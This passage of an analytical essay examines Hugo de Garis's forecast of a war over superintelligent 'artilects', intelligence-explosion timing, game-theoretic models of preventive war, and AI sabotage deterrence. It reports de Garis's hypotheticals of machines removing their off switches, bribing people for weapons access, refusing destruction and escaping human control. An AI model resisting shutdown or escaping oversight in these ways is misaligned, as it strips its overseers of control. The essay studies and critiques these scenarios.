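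| Machines stay below the human level | 2001 | Until about 2050 | Open, but looks too cautious |

De Garis missed the first target by a long way. The best chips of 2022 had 114 billion transistors, and his hand-held machine would need about nine trillion times as many components. At one doubling every two years, closing that gap would take 86 years. Engineers could close it sooner by stacking circuits into a solid block, but then they would have to deal with the heat.

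De Garis seems to have been too optimistic about hardware and too pessimistic about machine intelligence. In 2001 he doubted that machines would reach the human level within fifty years, whereas Chan and colleagues expected AI to automate most AI research within a few years of 2026. Machines learned to converse and teach from huge amounts of data, without storing a bit on every atom or using a complete map of the brain. This undermines his account of how artilects would arise, but it weakens his political argument less, because people's alarm depends mostly on what machines can do.

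### The Cosmists' case

De Garis gave the Cosmists six arguments. Three are reasons to want artilects: they could explore and understand a universe in which human life is brief and tiny, working towards them could satisfy religious feelings without contradicting science, and the people who built them would be creating gods. The other three are reasons to think nobody will be able to stop the work: people are curious by nature, millions of jobs will depend on artificial brains, and neither the United States nor China will let the other get ahead in intelligent weapons.

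De Garis thought the military pressure to build artilects was even stronger than the economic pressure, because governments could protect weapons laboratories and keep their work secret even if most of the public opposed it. This is a reasonable prediction about governments, but it doesn't show that building artilects would be right.

His most persuasive moral argument imagines a powerful alien visiting Earth three billion years ago, when all life is single-celled, and changing the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. There would then be no plants or animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis argued that if this would have been a tragedy, stopping evolution at the human level would be one too. The rise of larger creatures was bad for the bacteria they ate, but few people wish it had never happened. People also can't judge what they would give up by stopping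 evolution, just as a mouse can't study relativity.

The story is a fair argument that the world would lose something if nothing greater than humanity ever existed. It is much less convincing as a reason to risk human lives, because bacteria, unlike people, have no plans or families to lose. The story also assumes that what artilects made would be valuable, but nobody can be confident of that if their achievements are beyond human understanding.

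The argument from the size of the universe is weaker. De Garis thought humanity's extinction wouldn't matter on the scale of the universe, but the same is true of artilects, since an asteroid-sized mind is as insignificant as a person in a galaxy of 200 billion stars. He also thought it almost certain that countless other civilisations had already built artilects. If so, the universe would lose very little if humanity decided not to build them.

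### The Terrans' case

The Terrans' best argument is that nobody could predict how an artilect would behave. De Garis bred artificial brains and expected other engineers to do the same, because brains are too complex to design. Breeding selects a circuit for its score on a test, regardless of how it works inside. The resulting machine can be more complex than anything engineers could have planned, but they can't tell from its structure how it will act in a new situation. If they built in a rule against harming people, a later mutation might remove it, or the machine might remove it deliberately. Testing would reveal some faults, but testing a machine as intelligent as a person could itself be dangerous.

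Readers of his early essays suggested simpler precautions, such as an off switch or keeping artilects away from weapons. De Garis replied that a machine that knew about the switch would have a reason to get rid of it, and might offer someone a cure for cancer in return for help. It could bargain for access to weapons in the same way. He also pointed out that people might be unable to switch off a network without wrecking the economy that depended on it.

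This part of his case has held up well. Training today's leading systems also favours whatever works without showing why, although developers don't breed them by mutation. But the argument fits awkwardly with his claim that neuroscience will supply the design. As scientists learn more about how intelligence works, engineers need to rely less on blind selection and may be better able to predict what they build.

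The Terrans also object that if the Cosmists build an artilect, they will risk the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it, whereas a mountain climber risks mainly their own life. Moving the work into deep space wouldn't remove that risk, because artilects might come back.

De Garis's other Terran arguments appeal to a fear of anything alien, including children with machine parts in their brains. He said it hardly mattered politically whether the fear was justified, because if billions of people are frightened, their lives are worse and governments have to respond.

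From these starting points, de Garis's Terrans conclude that killing the Cosmists is justified. Nobody can calculate the risk from artilects, so the Terrans demand that it be zero. They compare killing millions of Cosmists to save billions of people with shooting a burglar who has started to kill one's family. Demanding a very low risk is sensible when the whole species is at stake, although a risk that nobody can calculate isn't necessarily large. But this doesn't justify killing the builders if closing their laboratories or imprisoning them would remove the danger. And Terrans who believed de Garis's own forecast would expect their attack to lead to billions of deaths, which makes the burglar comparison much weaker.

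### Could people merge with the machines?

Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI, which might leave no separate species to fight over. Some Cyborgs in de Garis's account similarly hope that if everyone becomes an artilect, the Cosmists will get their higher beings and nobody will be left behind. The BBC programme *Human V2.0*, which de Garis recommended in 2008, featured Kurzweil as the optimist and de Garis as the pessimist.

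De Garis called this naive, because it would work only if everyone changed at the same rate. Millions or even billions of people would refuse to change much, and they would see those who did as artilects in human disguise. By his figures, even a cubic millimetre of artificial brain would process billions of trillions of times as much as the brain it was injected into. He imagined a mother having such an implant put into her newborn baby. The child would look the same, but only a tiny fraction of its thinking would be human, and Terrans would say that she had in effect killed it. Hidden implants would make matters worse, because people couldn't tell who had them.

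He is surely right that people would change at different rates, but that alone doesn't show that they would go to war. His implant example makes war seem easier to infer than it is, because one injection turns a human into an artilect. The first brain implants that improve healthy people might only give them slightly better memories. De Garis accepted that the human and artificial parts of a Cyborg might contribute about equally for a time. During that period, people could get used to Cyborgs as friends and relatives or learn to resent them, and we can't tell from his arithmetic which is more likely.

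### A builder who warned against building

De Garis was on both sides of the argument, writing in 2001 that "publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist". For about ten years he had presented both cases without choosing between them, until friends accused him of hypocrisy for expecting humanity to make a choice that he avoided. He decided that never building artilects would be a "cosmic tragedy". But he also had a recurring nightmare in which artilects killed his descendants. He knew something of what mass murder does to a family because his second wife's mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz.

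De Garis justified continuing his work by saying that near-human machines were decades away and that useful robots would free people from dull and dangerous jobs in the meantime. He also doubted that brain building would stop if he did. He said he would warn the public as he worked, so that people could still choose to stop the Cosmists. When he asked himself whether he would continue if he were certain that billions would die, he did not give a clear answer. He wrote that his Cosmist side would, but that the idea was "totally repulsive" to him as a human being.

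In his essay *Hugo de Garis*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called de Garis "a seething, bubbling mass of contradictions" for building brains while telling people that brain building might destroy the world. The philosopher Peter Singer told de Garis in an email that he wasn't sure whether to consider him a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time".

None of this makes the prediction false. People who build a dangerous technology may understand it best, and de Garis's sympathy for both sides helped him argue for each. But he had reasons to exaggerate the conflict. He hoped for a Hollywood film on the subject and had helped found a small company called Artilect Productions. He admitted describing the two camps in black and white "for dramatic effect", when most people would probably have some sympathy with both.

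### Where the billions come from

De Garis based his predicted death toll on a graph of three conflicts. He put the deaths at 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He said that extending the curve to the late twenty-first century gives billions of deaths.

The projected toll depends on the curve. By de Garis's figures, the death toll of a major war rose 50- to 100-fold between 1815 and 1945. If it keeps growing exponentially at the same rate, a major war in 2090 will kill between 4 and 17 billion people, and the upper figure is probably more people than will be alive. If it rises linearly, the toll will be about 105 to 210 million. The First World War fits the exponential curve better, but three wars that he selected himself are not enough to establish a law. Von Foerster and colleagues' population curve failed even though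 they had far more data.

A graph of this kind also can't show that a war will happen. At most, it suggests how many people would die if one did. More than eighty years have passed since the Second World War without another war on that scale, and the graph can't reflect that evidence.

Destructive weapons are a better reason than a trend line to expect an enormous toll. In 1990 de Garis mentioned the possibility of a nuclear war that would kill billions. But rival powers with opposed ideologies have had nuclear weapons for decades without fighting such a war, which weakens his forecast. He would have to show that a dispute over artilects is more likely to lead to such a war, and his main reason is that the survival of the whole species would be at stake.

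### The votes of his audiences

De Garis often ended his lectures by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. He at first expected about 10% to vote yes, but the results were usually close to 50/50, ranging from about 40/60 to 60/40. He concluded that the question divides people, and that such an even split would make the war more bitter.

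De Garis himself also considered that his listeners might have been voting almost at random, because the ideas were new to most of them. The figures fit this explanation very well. If 100 people each toss a coin, the number of heads will be between 40 and 60, the range he reported, about 96% of the time.

He tried to change the result by describing gigadeath more vividly and giving more of the Terran arguments, but the votes stayed near the middle. He took this as a sign that people were deeply torn. It is at least as good evidence that they were guessing, because if they had been weighing the danger, a more frightening account of it should have won some of them over to the Terrans.

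The audiences were also not typical of the public. They had chosen to hear a talk by de Garis, who builds artificial brains and finds the prospect of artilects magnificent. He didn't report how many people voted or in how many places, and voters risked nothing by raising a hand for a machine that might exist in a century.

De Garis did not fully trust the votes himself. In the 2001 draft he expected most people to side with the Terrans "when push really comes to shove", because he thought fear was stronger than curiosity about the cosmos. That would be a very different conflict, with most of the world's people and governments against a small, determined minority. Billions would then die only if the minority had weapons powerful enough to kill them.

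De Garis's conversations with his listeners may be more useful than the votes. Only a minority were clearly on one side, and most felt strongly both ways, as he did. He found this depressing because both cases were so powerful. But people who can see the force of the other side's argument are more likely to accept a compromise, such as a limit on machine intelligence.

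## Does the predicted war depend on an intelligence explosion?

De Garis predicted much the same war in 1990 and in 2008. In 1990 he expected machines to become godlike by improving themselves, but in 2008 he expected people to improve them. Between those years, he conceded that a fast enough intelligence explosion would prevent the war.

### Self-improvement in de Garis's texts

In his 1990 paper, de Garis described an intelligence explosion. Artilects would experiment on themselves, changing parts of their own structure at random and keeping the changes that worked. The smarter a machine became, the better and faster it would redesign itself, until it might reach a take-off point beyond which people would seem to it as mice seem to us. He made self-modification part of what "artilect" meant. He accepted that people would also build intelligent machines that stayed obedient, but he didn't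 count these as artilects or worry about them.

De Garis also pointed out that a machine that changes its own highest-level structures has nothing above them to judge whether the change is an improvement. He thought it might have to rely on survival as the test, as evolution does. But a failed experiment might refuse to let its maker destroy it, and since it would be practically immortal, it would use up resources forever. Judging improvement is easier for a machine with a narrower aim, such as designing better chips, because it can score each new version on that task.

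In the 2001 draft of de Garis's book, people build the first artilects, and self-improvement begins only when more advanced ones take over their own evolution. He then imagined a chain of successors, in which artilects with parts the size of molecules might build "femtolects", with parts the size of the particles inside an atomic nucleus. These parts would be a million times smaller, so they could signal a million times faster and 10¹⁸ times as many would fit in the same space, giving 10²⁴ times the processing. He speculated that each further step down in size might take less time than the one before and bring its own war. But the chain starts only after artilects exist, so it can't cause the conflict between Cosmists and Terrans.

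Many of de Garis's colleagues believed that computers would suddenly become much smarter once they matched human intelligence. He thought they would eventually be proved right, but probably not within fifty years. He saw the brain as a jumble of parts that evolution had added one after another. Scientists would work out one part at a time, and engineers would add each discovery to their machines, so machine intelligence would climb in steps over decades. He said this was an assumption and might be wrong. If engineers needed only a few of these discoveries, artilects could escape human control "in seconds", and the whole debate would become irrelevant.

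This assumption now looks wrong, since researchers advanced AI without waiting for neuroscience. Anyone who still expects AI to improve slowly needs another reason, such as diminishing returns to research or a shortage of computing power for experiments.

De Garis predicted billions of deaths even though the 2008 paper has no machines that redesign themselves. He did describe a weaker feedback loop, in which neuroscientists test their theories on artificial brains and engineers use the results to build better brains. This is recursive self-improvement in the widest sense, but people set the pace and use the machines as laboratory equipment.

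### How much time does the war need?

De Garis wrote that a reader's question about timing made him think more than any other he received. The reader argued that if artificial brains improved exponentially, people would find out whether the brains were hostile before the Cosmists and Terrans had finished arguing. De Garis agreed that if machines reached the human level within about ten years, there would be no time for a war. He thought the public and governments would need five to ten years to react once they saw real signs of intelligence in household products.

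He called the time available for a war to develop the "climbing time". It runs from the first signs of machine intelligence to the start of explosive growth. He thought less than five years would probably be too short, while ten might be enough. He expected the climb to begin no earlier than 2030 and to last at least ten years, probably much longer.

De Garis illustrated how exponential growth can surprise people by listing a quantity that starts at 0.1 and keeps doubling. The first eight values, up to 12.8, look small, but after 20 doublings the quantity reaches 104,857.6. The same list can illustrate how the speed of growth affects the predicted war. If people notice the first signs of machine intelligence at 1.6 and machines match people at 102.4, six doublings separate the two points. Ten more doublings take the machines to 1,024 times the human level.

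| Time for each doubling | From first signs to human level | From human level to 1,024 times that |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 years | 20 years |
| 20 months | 10 years | 16.7 years |
| 10 months | 5 years | 8.3 years |
| 3 months | 18 months | 2.5 years |
| 1 month | 6 months | 10 months |

De Garis did not make this calculation, and the levels are arbitrary because intelligence has no agreed scale. But the calculation shows that exponential growth could be too fast for his war even if the growth rate never increased. With these levels, any doubling time under ten months leaves less than his minimum of five years.

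Faster growth in machine intelligence shortens both the time machines take to reach the human level and the time they then take to far surpass it, with opposite effects on the chance of war. The Terrans have a stronger reason to attack early if machines would soon leave people far behind, but neither camp has time to organise if machines also reach the human level quickly.

The doubling time could differ before and after machines reach the human level. If each doubling took 20 months up to that level and one month after it, the camps would have ten years to form, and machines would then be a thousand times beyond the human level in less than a year. De Garis's war fits this pattern best. The most dangerous case is slow progress to the human level during which people expect an intelligence explosion to follow.

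By de Garis's own test, the time available may now be too short. If the climb began when conversational software spread in the early 2020s, and if Chan and colleagues are right that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, the climb could last less than ten years. His Cosmists would also be short of equipment, because machine intelligence has advanced much further than the asteroid colonies and molecular robots that were supposed to arm them. De Garis expected space travel to be cheap by the time of the climb, so that enough Cosmists could leave Earth to be a serious force.

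### What the war requires

De Garis never listed the conditions for his war, but his argument seems to need at least these five:

- Vastly superhuman machines are possible, or many people believe they are.
- Many people think such machines might kill everyone.
- Many others want to build them anyway.
- The chance to stop them is running out.
- Both sides have the time and the means to arm.

An intelligence explosion is one way to get vastly superhuman machines, but faster hardware could also produce a very large gap between machines and people. De Garis pointed out that electronic signals travel about a million times faster than signals in the brain. A four-year doctorate takes about 8,000 working hours, or 28.8 million seconds, so he estimated that an artilect with only human intelligence could finish one in about 30 seconds. Fast signals don't guarantee equally fast thought, because a machine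 may need many more steps to reach the same answer. But even a machine that thought only a thousand times faster than a person would finish in an eight-hour day, without having to improve itself.

Fear doesn't require an intelligence explosion either, since a powerful machine that nobody can predict is frightening enough. But the possibility of one makes the fear worse, because a failed factory test could then be more than an industrial accident. In the 2001 draft, the Terrans want to forbid companies even to test near-human machines in the factory, because a machine might rapidly become superintelligent during the test.

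An early explosion could leave people less time to become afraid, because the incidents that turn the public against artilects in de Garis's scenario can happen only before it. He expected these "partial disasters" to be caused by machines intelligent enough to be dangerous but not intelligent enough to start an explosion.

Ordinary demand can keep AI research going. De Garis expected nearly every institution to want slightly smarter computers to solve some problem, and he called this "creeping Cosmism". People who would never call themselves Cosmists would therefore pay for the research. But someone who wants a better household robot is unlikely to risk their life for the right to build godlike machines. The predicted war also requires committed Cosmists, and de Garis expected religious awe to inspire that commitment.

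An intelligence explosion would most affect how urgently the Terrans felt they had to act. If a machine could go from the human level to far beyond it in weeks, they would have to act before any machine reached the human level. De Garis gave other reasons for urgency. Millions of jobs would come to depend on the AI industry, and Cosmists might move out of reach. In 2008, he added that the growing number of Cyborgs in daily life would bring the Terrans' first strike closer. But these pressures build gradually. There is no particular day on which an economy becomes too dependent on AI to give it up, so the Terrans could always wait another year. Expecting an explosion would give them a much clearer deadline, even if nobody knew the date.

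Of the conditions for the predicted war, an intelligence explosion would help least with arming both sides. Superintelligent machines might design new weapons very quickly, but whoever controlled the machines would get the weapons, and that would probably be the Cosmists. A short, one-sided war would be more likely than the mutual slaughter de Garis described. In his version, the Cosmists need time to catch up with the Terrans. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarised a *Wired* interview in which de Garis expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists into space, forcing the Cosmists to develop weapons as fast as they could. Finney contrasted this with Moravec's suggestion that AIs in space would leave Earth alone for some time while their skills matured.

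The time needed to arm also depends on who the two sides are. De Garis thought the division would probably not follow geography and would lead to "a kind of planetary civil war", though he did not rule out a geographical split. Scattered supporters of a cause need years to build an army, while governments with nuclear weapons can already kill enormous numbers of people.

### Four ways the technology could develop

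De Garis discussed parts of the following cases, but the conclusions in the table are inferences from his premises, not his own forecasts.

| Case | Is the chance to stop the machines running out? | Can both camps arm? | Most likely conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superhuman machines | No, though people may think so | Yes | Scattered violence that fades as progress stalls |
| A slow rise over decades | Yes, gradually | Yes | A long political dispute that could become a war |
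| A fast rise that people foresee | Yes, and people know it | Only with years of warning | A mass war after a long warning, a crackdown after a short one |
| A fast rise in one laboratory that few notice | Yes, but few people know | No | No war between the camps, but possibly one with the machines |

#### No superhuman machines

De Garis expected that if progress stalled, intellectuals would run out of things to say about artilects and wait for a new advance, and the public would tire of repeated warnings. Terrans might still sabotage factories after an accident with a robot, and a mistaken belief that artilects were close could keep the quarrel going for a while. But every year without progress would make that belief harder to maintain, and neither side would have a reason to strike now instead of later.

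#### A slow rise

De Garis mostly had this case in mind, and it can meet all five conditions. But a slow rise also gives people time to find a peaceful way out. De Garis noted that people adapt easily and become less afraid of a constant threat, although he did not think the complacency would last. He called it "definitely a plausible scenario" that people would get used to gradually improving artilects and that the artilects would then leave the planet. He rejected it as a forecast because he thought Terran leaders would never accept the risk. Yet those leaders would have to persuade people who had lived safely with intelligent machines for years, which would get harder the longer the machines remained safe.

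In the 2001 story, machine intelligence rises slowly enough for the Terrans to get almost everything they want through ordinary politics, and nearly every country bans advanced artilects. The Cosmists then set up a secret colony, which leads to the war. The human designers there soon reach the limits of their own intelligence and have to let the artilects design themselves. Not long afterward, the Terrans discover the colony. De Garis did not say that self-improvement is why the Terrans can't wait, but it would explain their hurry. The slow rise creates the two camps, and the prospect of a fast one could then push them into war.

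He also imagined a scenario in which the Cosmists escape, build their artilects and see them leave the solar system without hurting anyone. He wrote that this scenario "might just be the one that happens in reality", but he thought it unlikely because billions of Terrans would have far more ideas than a few hundred colonists. For example, the Terrans could catch the fleeing ship with a missile that accelerated harder than human passengers could survive.

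That reasoning works only if there is no intelligence explosion in the colony. If the colony's artilects improved themselves quickly, they could invent faster than everyone on Earth, and the Terrans would lose the advantage of their numbers. The colonists might then escape, or defeat Earth before it could respond, and neither outcome would be the evenly matched war that de Garis predicted.

#### A fast rise that people foresee

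Ten years of warning is probably the most dangerous case, because people would have time to form movements and acquire weapons, and they would all know that they would soon lose the chance to stop the machines.

With only a year or two of warning, a crackdown seems more likely than a war. Governments already have police and armies, so one that wanted to stop the work could close the laboratories long before the Cosmists had an army. De Garis considered a quick Terran victory that killed "only a few million" people, but dismissed it because both groups would see the problem coming and prepare. That reason fails if the warning is short. The result might still be terrible, but it would not be gigadeath, and arresting the researchers might be enough to stop the work.

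This conclusion changes if a nuclear-armed government is building the machines itself. Such a government would need no time to arm, so rivalry between states could lead to an enormous war at short notice. But that would be a war between countries, and people on both sides might want artilects.

#### A fast rise that few notice

De Garis estimated that national research laboratories can be a decade or more ahead of what the public knows, and companies a few years ahead. He also expected alarmed researchers to resign from weapons laboratories, leaving a higher proportion of Cosmists among those who stayed. If AI advanced to superintelligence faster than the public could find out about it, the two camps would never form.

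The large data centres used for modern AI are difficult to hide, but outsiders can't see how fast the software inside them is improving. In a software intelligence explosion, a laboratory could make enormous progress without building anything new that might be visible to neighbours or satellites.

De Garis wrote that if machine intelligence rose too quickly for an artilect war to occur, there might still be a species dominance war between humans and artilects. The Terrans' whole purpose in fighting the Cosmists would be to avoid that war, because they would have some hope of defeating other people but none of defeating artilects. A very fast intelligence explosion could therefore prevent the war he predicted and still lead to the outcome the Terrans feared most.

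### Belief in an explosion

The Terrans in de Garis's story attack before the artilects become too powerful, so the start of the war depends on what the Terrans believe will happen. De Garis partly recognised this when he wrote that uncertainty about the singularity would give them another argument. As long as nobody could rule out a sudden intelligence explosion, they could say that no experiment with advanced machines was safe.

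The argument can be taken further than he took it, because a belief in an explosion could cause a war even if no explosion was coming. Suppose the returns to AI research are too low for runaway growth, but many Terrans are convinced that a laboratory is months away from it. They have the same reason to attack as if they were right, and if the laboratory's supporters expect the attack, they have the same reason to arm. People might never learn that the danger was imaginary, because the attack would have destroyed the project that could have shown it.

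Better measurements of AI progress could reduce this risk but are unlikely to remove it. Ord showed that returns observed over a limited period can't settle whether an explosion will follow, so informed people could keep disagreeing until the answer no longer mattered. Loose language also makes misunderstanding more likely. When Altman said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, a listener using de Garis's definition could have concluded that a machine was already redesigning itself faster than people could follow.

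Still, believing in an intelligence explosion doesn't commit anyone to violence. The same belief could lead people to support inspections or an agreed limit on research, or to give up if they thought nobody could stop the explosion. De Garis's Terrans have to believe both that the explosion is close enough to be urgent and that killing the Cosmists would prevent it. His own forecast gives them little reason for the second belief, because in it new Cosmists keep trying after every defeat until they succeed.

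## When would it be rational to strike first?

De Garis's Terrans attack because they expect to lose any later war. Political scientists call this a preventive war, which a side starts because it expects to be much weaker later. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

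Fearon argued that a decline in power can't explain a war by itself. War is destructive, so there should be a peaceful deal that leaves both sides better off than fighting. The rising side has good reason to offer one, to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. Explaining war as a rational choice therefore requires showing why the two sides can't reach such a deal. Fearon found two convincing answers. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to lie about them. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody can force it to keep its word.

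### A bargain that nobody can enforce

Suppose that two sides, A and B, share a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A is stronger now, but B is rising. War costs each side 0.1, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on. A would win a war now with a chance of 0.7, so attacking is worth

2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3

If A waits, its chance of winning falls to 0.05. Fighting in the second period would then be worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 to B, so B won't accept less than that, and at most 0.15 is left for A. Even if B gives up the whole of the first prize to keep the peace, A gets at most

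1 + 0.15 = 1.15

So A attacks. War gives A 1.3 and B 0.5, for a total of 1.8 instead of 2. Both would do better if A took 1.4 and B took 0.6. But B would then have to hand over 0.4 of the second prize at a time when it could get 0.85 by fighting. A can see this in advance, so it won't rely on B's promise, even if B means it.

If A's chance falls only to 0.5, fighting later is worth just 0.4 to B. B can then credibly leave A up to 0.6, so A can get up to 1.6 from peace, which means a bargain exists.

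| A's chance of winning later | Most that A can get from peace | Value to A of war now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | A bargain exists |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | A bargain exists, if B is generous later |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | A is indifferent |
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.3 | A attacks |

The third column is the same in every row, so whether A attacks depends on the size of the expected shift in power. Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this holds much more generally. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts more in a single period than the savings from not fighting can offset.

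Powell also worked through a version with endless periods, in which war destroys a fraction d of the prize. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, war follows when

D(1 − d) > d

where D is the rise in the stronger-growing side's chance of winning from one period to the next. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, D has to be more than about 0.11. A jump of 0.65 in one period easily passes that mark. If the same rise comes in ten equal steps of 0.065, no single step is large enough to rule out a bargain.

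If machines improve over decades, the sides can adjust their bargain as they go. An intelligence explosion would put most of the shift in power into one period, and the rising side couldn't concede enough in advance to make up for it.

The formula also gives a reason to doubt that gigadeath could ever be rational. D can't be more than 1, so if war destroys at least half of what is at stake, no shift in power is large enough to make attacking worthwhile. The Terrans can answer that the model assumes some prize will be left to share. The declining side in Fearon's model attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, but the Terrans fear that nobody will be left alive.

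Fearon's main historical case is 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's army would keep growing and that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, which could break up Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Even so, Fearon didn't think the preventive motive caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and their fear of a stronger Russia made them more willing to risk being wrong.

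### Doubt, danger and inspection

In the example, A knows exactly how far its chances will fall, but a real government or movement would have to guess. Suppose A thinks its chance will fall to 0.05 if an intelligence explosion happens and to 0.5 if it doesn't. The most it can expect from peace is then 1.6 minus 0.45 times the probability of an explosion, which is less than 1.3 if that probability is above two-thirds. A would then be attacking because of a forecast that could be wrong.

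B can't easily talk A out of striking first. A laboratory on the verge of an intelligence explosion would have strong reason to deny it, so A learns little from a denial. Fearon's two explanations reinforce each other here, since A can't trust what B says about the present or promises about the future.

The example also leaves out the possibility that the machine is dangerous to everyone, including its builder. Suppose A's chance of winning falls only to 0.5, but B's machine might destroy everything before the second period. If that risk is above 50%, the most A can get from peace again falls below 1.3. A then has a reason to attack, similar to the Terrans', even though it would still have an even chance in a later war.

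The conclusion changes if A wants to build the machine itself. With a 50% risk that its own machine destroys the second prize, winning is worth only 1.5, and attacking is worth 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.95. The machine's danger is therefore a much weaker reason to strike for people who want it for themselves than for people who want nobody to have it. The danger also gives B a reason to stop, independent of A's threats.

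Inspection could solve the commitment problem if it let B make a binding promise. Fearon pointed out that a rising side can gain by giving up some sources of its future strength, because this may save it from attack. He interpreted the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. In the example, B might agree to limit its computing power so that A's chance falls only to 0.5. B could then keep up to 0.7 in peace, compared with 0.5 from a war. This works only if A can check that B is respecting the limit.

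### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments now face a version of this problem. Chan and colleagues warned that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare, and that this prospect could lead rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. In a summary of the work, they said that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke an international conflict.

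In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using this fear to keep the peace. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. Under MAIM, states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, and the expectation of sabotage would deter them all from trying.

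The attacks would start small and escalate if the project continued. Spies might sabotage it first. Open cyberattacks would come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted states to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

In the worked example, A has to choose between a full war and a hopeless future. Sabotage would give it a less drastic option, which is to keep its chances from falling. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence also slows both sides down, instead of speeding them up as a race does. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and is able to sabotage it. Critics have challenged both conditions.

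#### Could rivals see an explosion coming?

Hendrycks has suggested a red line under which states would act if a rival had thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He thought the resulting intelligence explosion would probably take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 essay in a MIRI series where authors speak for themselves, examines this red line in detail.

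The essay objects that automation increases gradually, so a state could approach the line in small steps without ever clearly crossing it. This might look like the rise in the AI-led share of Anthropic's research, which by the company's figures went from about 1% to 26% within months. No day in that period would have been an obvious time to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes a similar point and warns that rivals would watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia".

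Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but they may be poor measures of AI progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that surprised senior American officials because better algorithms had made it much cheaper to develop than its American rivals.

The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and act too late. Watching more closely is also risky, as AI Frontiers noted, because a spy who can tell how far a rival has got can often steal the rival's methods too.

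AI Frontiers also described how the threat of sabotage could reinforce itself. Each side expects to be attacked if it looks close to success, so each wants to attack first. Such a war would be pre-emptive rather than preventive, because the motive is the advantage of striking first, not fear of a long-term loss of power. Fearon compared this kind of situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but neither of whom trusts the other not to shoot him in the back.

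He showed that no peaceful division is stable if the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose the prize is worth 1 for a single period and war again costs each side 0.1. If A has a 0.65 chance of winning when it attacks first but only a 0.4 chance when B does, the advantage is 0.25. This exceeds the combined costs of 0.2, so at least one side will prefer to attack however the prize is divided.

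Fearon doubted that this logic often causes wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 thought that striking first was a great advantage, but they had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons. That history is less reassuring about AI, because its capabilities change so quickly that rivals may have no such experience.

#### Could sabotage stop one?

In the worked example, victory settles everything, but sabotage might only cause a delay. The MIRI essay notes that developers can restore a saved version of a model if somebody damages it during training. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay's author also took part in war games about AI in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other, which slowed both sides but stopped neither.

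In the example, if A wins but B recovers by the second period, attacking is worth only 0.7 − 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.75, while peace could be worth 1.15. A single expensive attack that buys a little time isn't worth it. Cheap sabotage that A can repeat might be, but *Against racing to AGI* expects states to protect their projects better as AI improves. If cyberattacks and spies stopped working, only missiles would be left, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

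The essay also found a circular argument in the plan for inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues said the threat of an attack would help states demand inspections from their rivals. But until inspectors arrive, a state may not be able to tell whether its rival has crossed the line that is supposed to trigger the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeated in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argued that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway and needed measures to make the situation more stable. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks such threats can simply be avoided, but it doesn't show that the threats would work. An unreliable threat may be worse than none if it makes both sides nervous.

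The MIRI essay suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Rivals could then see a violation more easily and would have longer to respond, but everybody would have to wait for some of AI's benefits. The line would have to come before a state had enough computers for a software intelligence explosion, because after that the state might not need to build anything new.

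### How far would power shift?

Fearon himself doubts, in a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that AI would shift power far enough to justify a preventive war. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most things at least as well as people, and Fearon uses the term broadly enough to include superintelligence.

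His main argument is that a country with nuclear weapons can still destroy an attacker's cities, however clever the attacker's machines are. The country can disconnect the systems that control its weapons from outside networks. If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. An attack meant to destroy all its weapons at once would be extremely complicated, and nobody could test it beforehand. The state that got AGI first would therefore still be afraid to invade.

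Nuclear weapons also make war more destructive. If each side loses 0.2 by fighting in the worked example, instead of 0.1, attacking now is worth 1.2 to A. A can get at least that much from peace even if its chance of winning later falls to zero. If the losses from fighting are any higher, A is better off with a bargain. This is a good reason to think a rational government would hesitate before attacking a nuclear-armed rival over AI.

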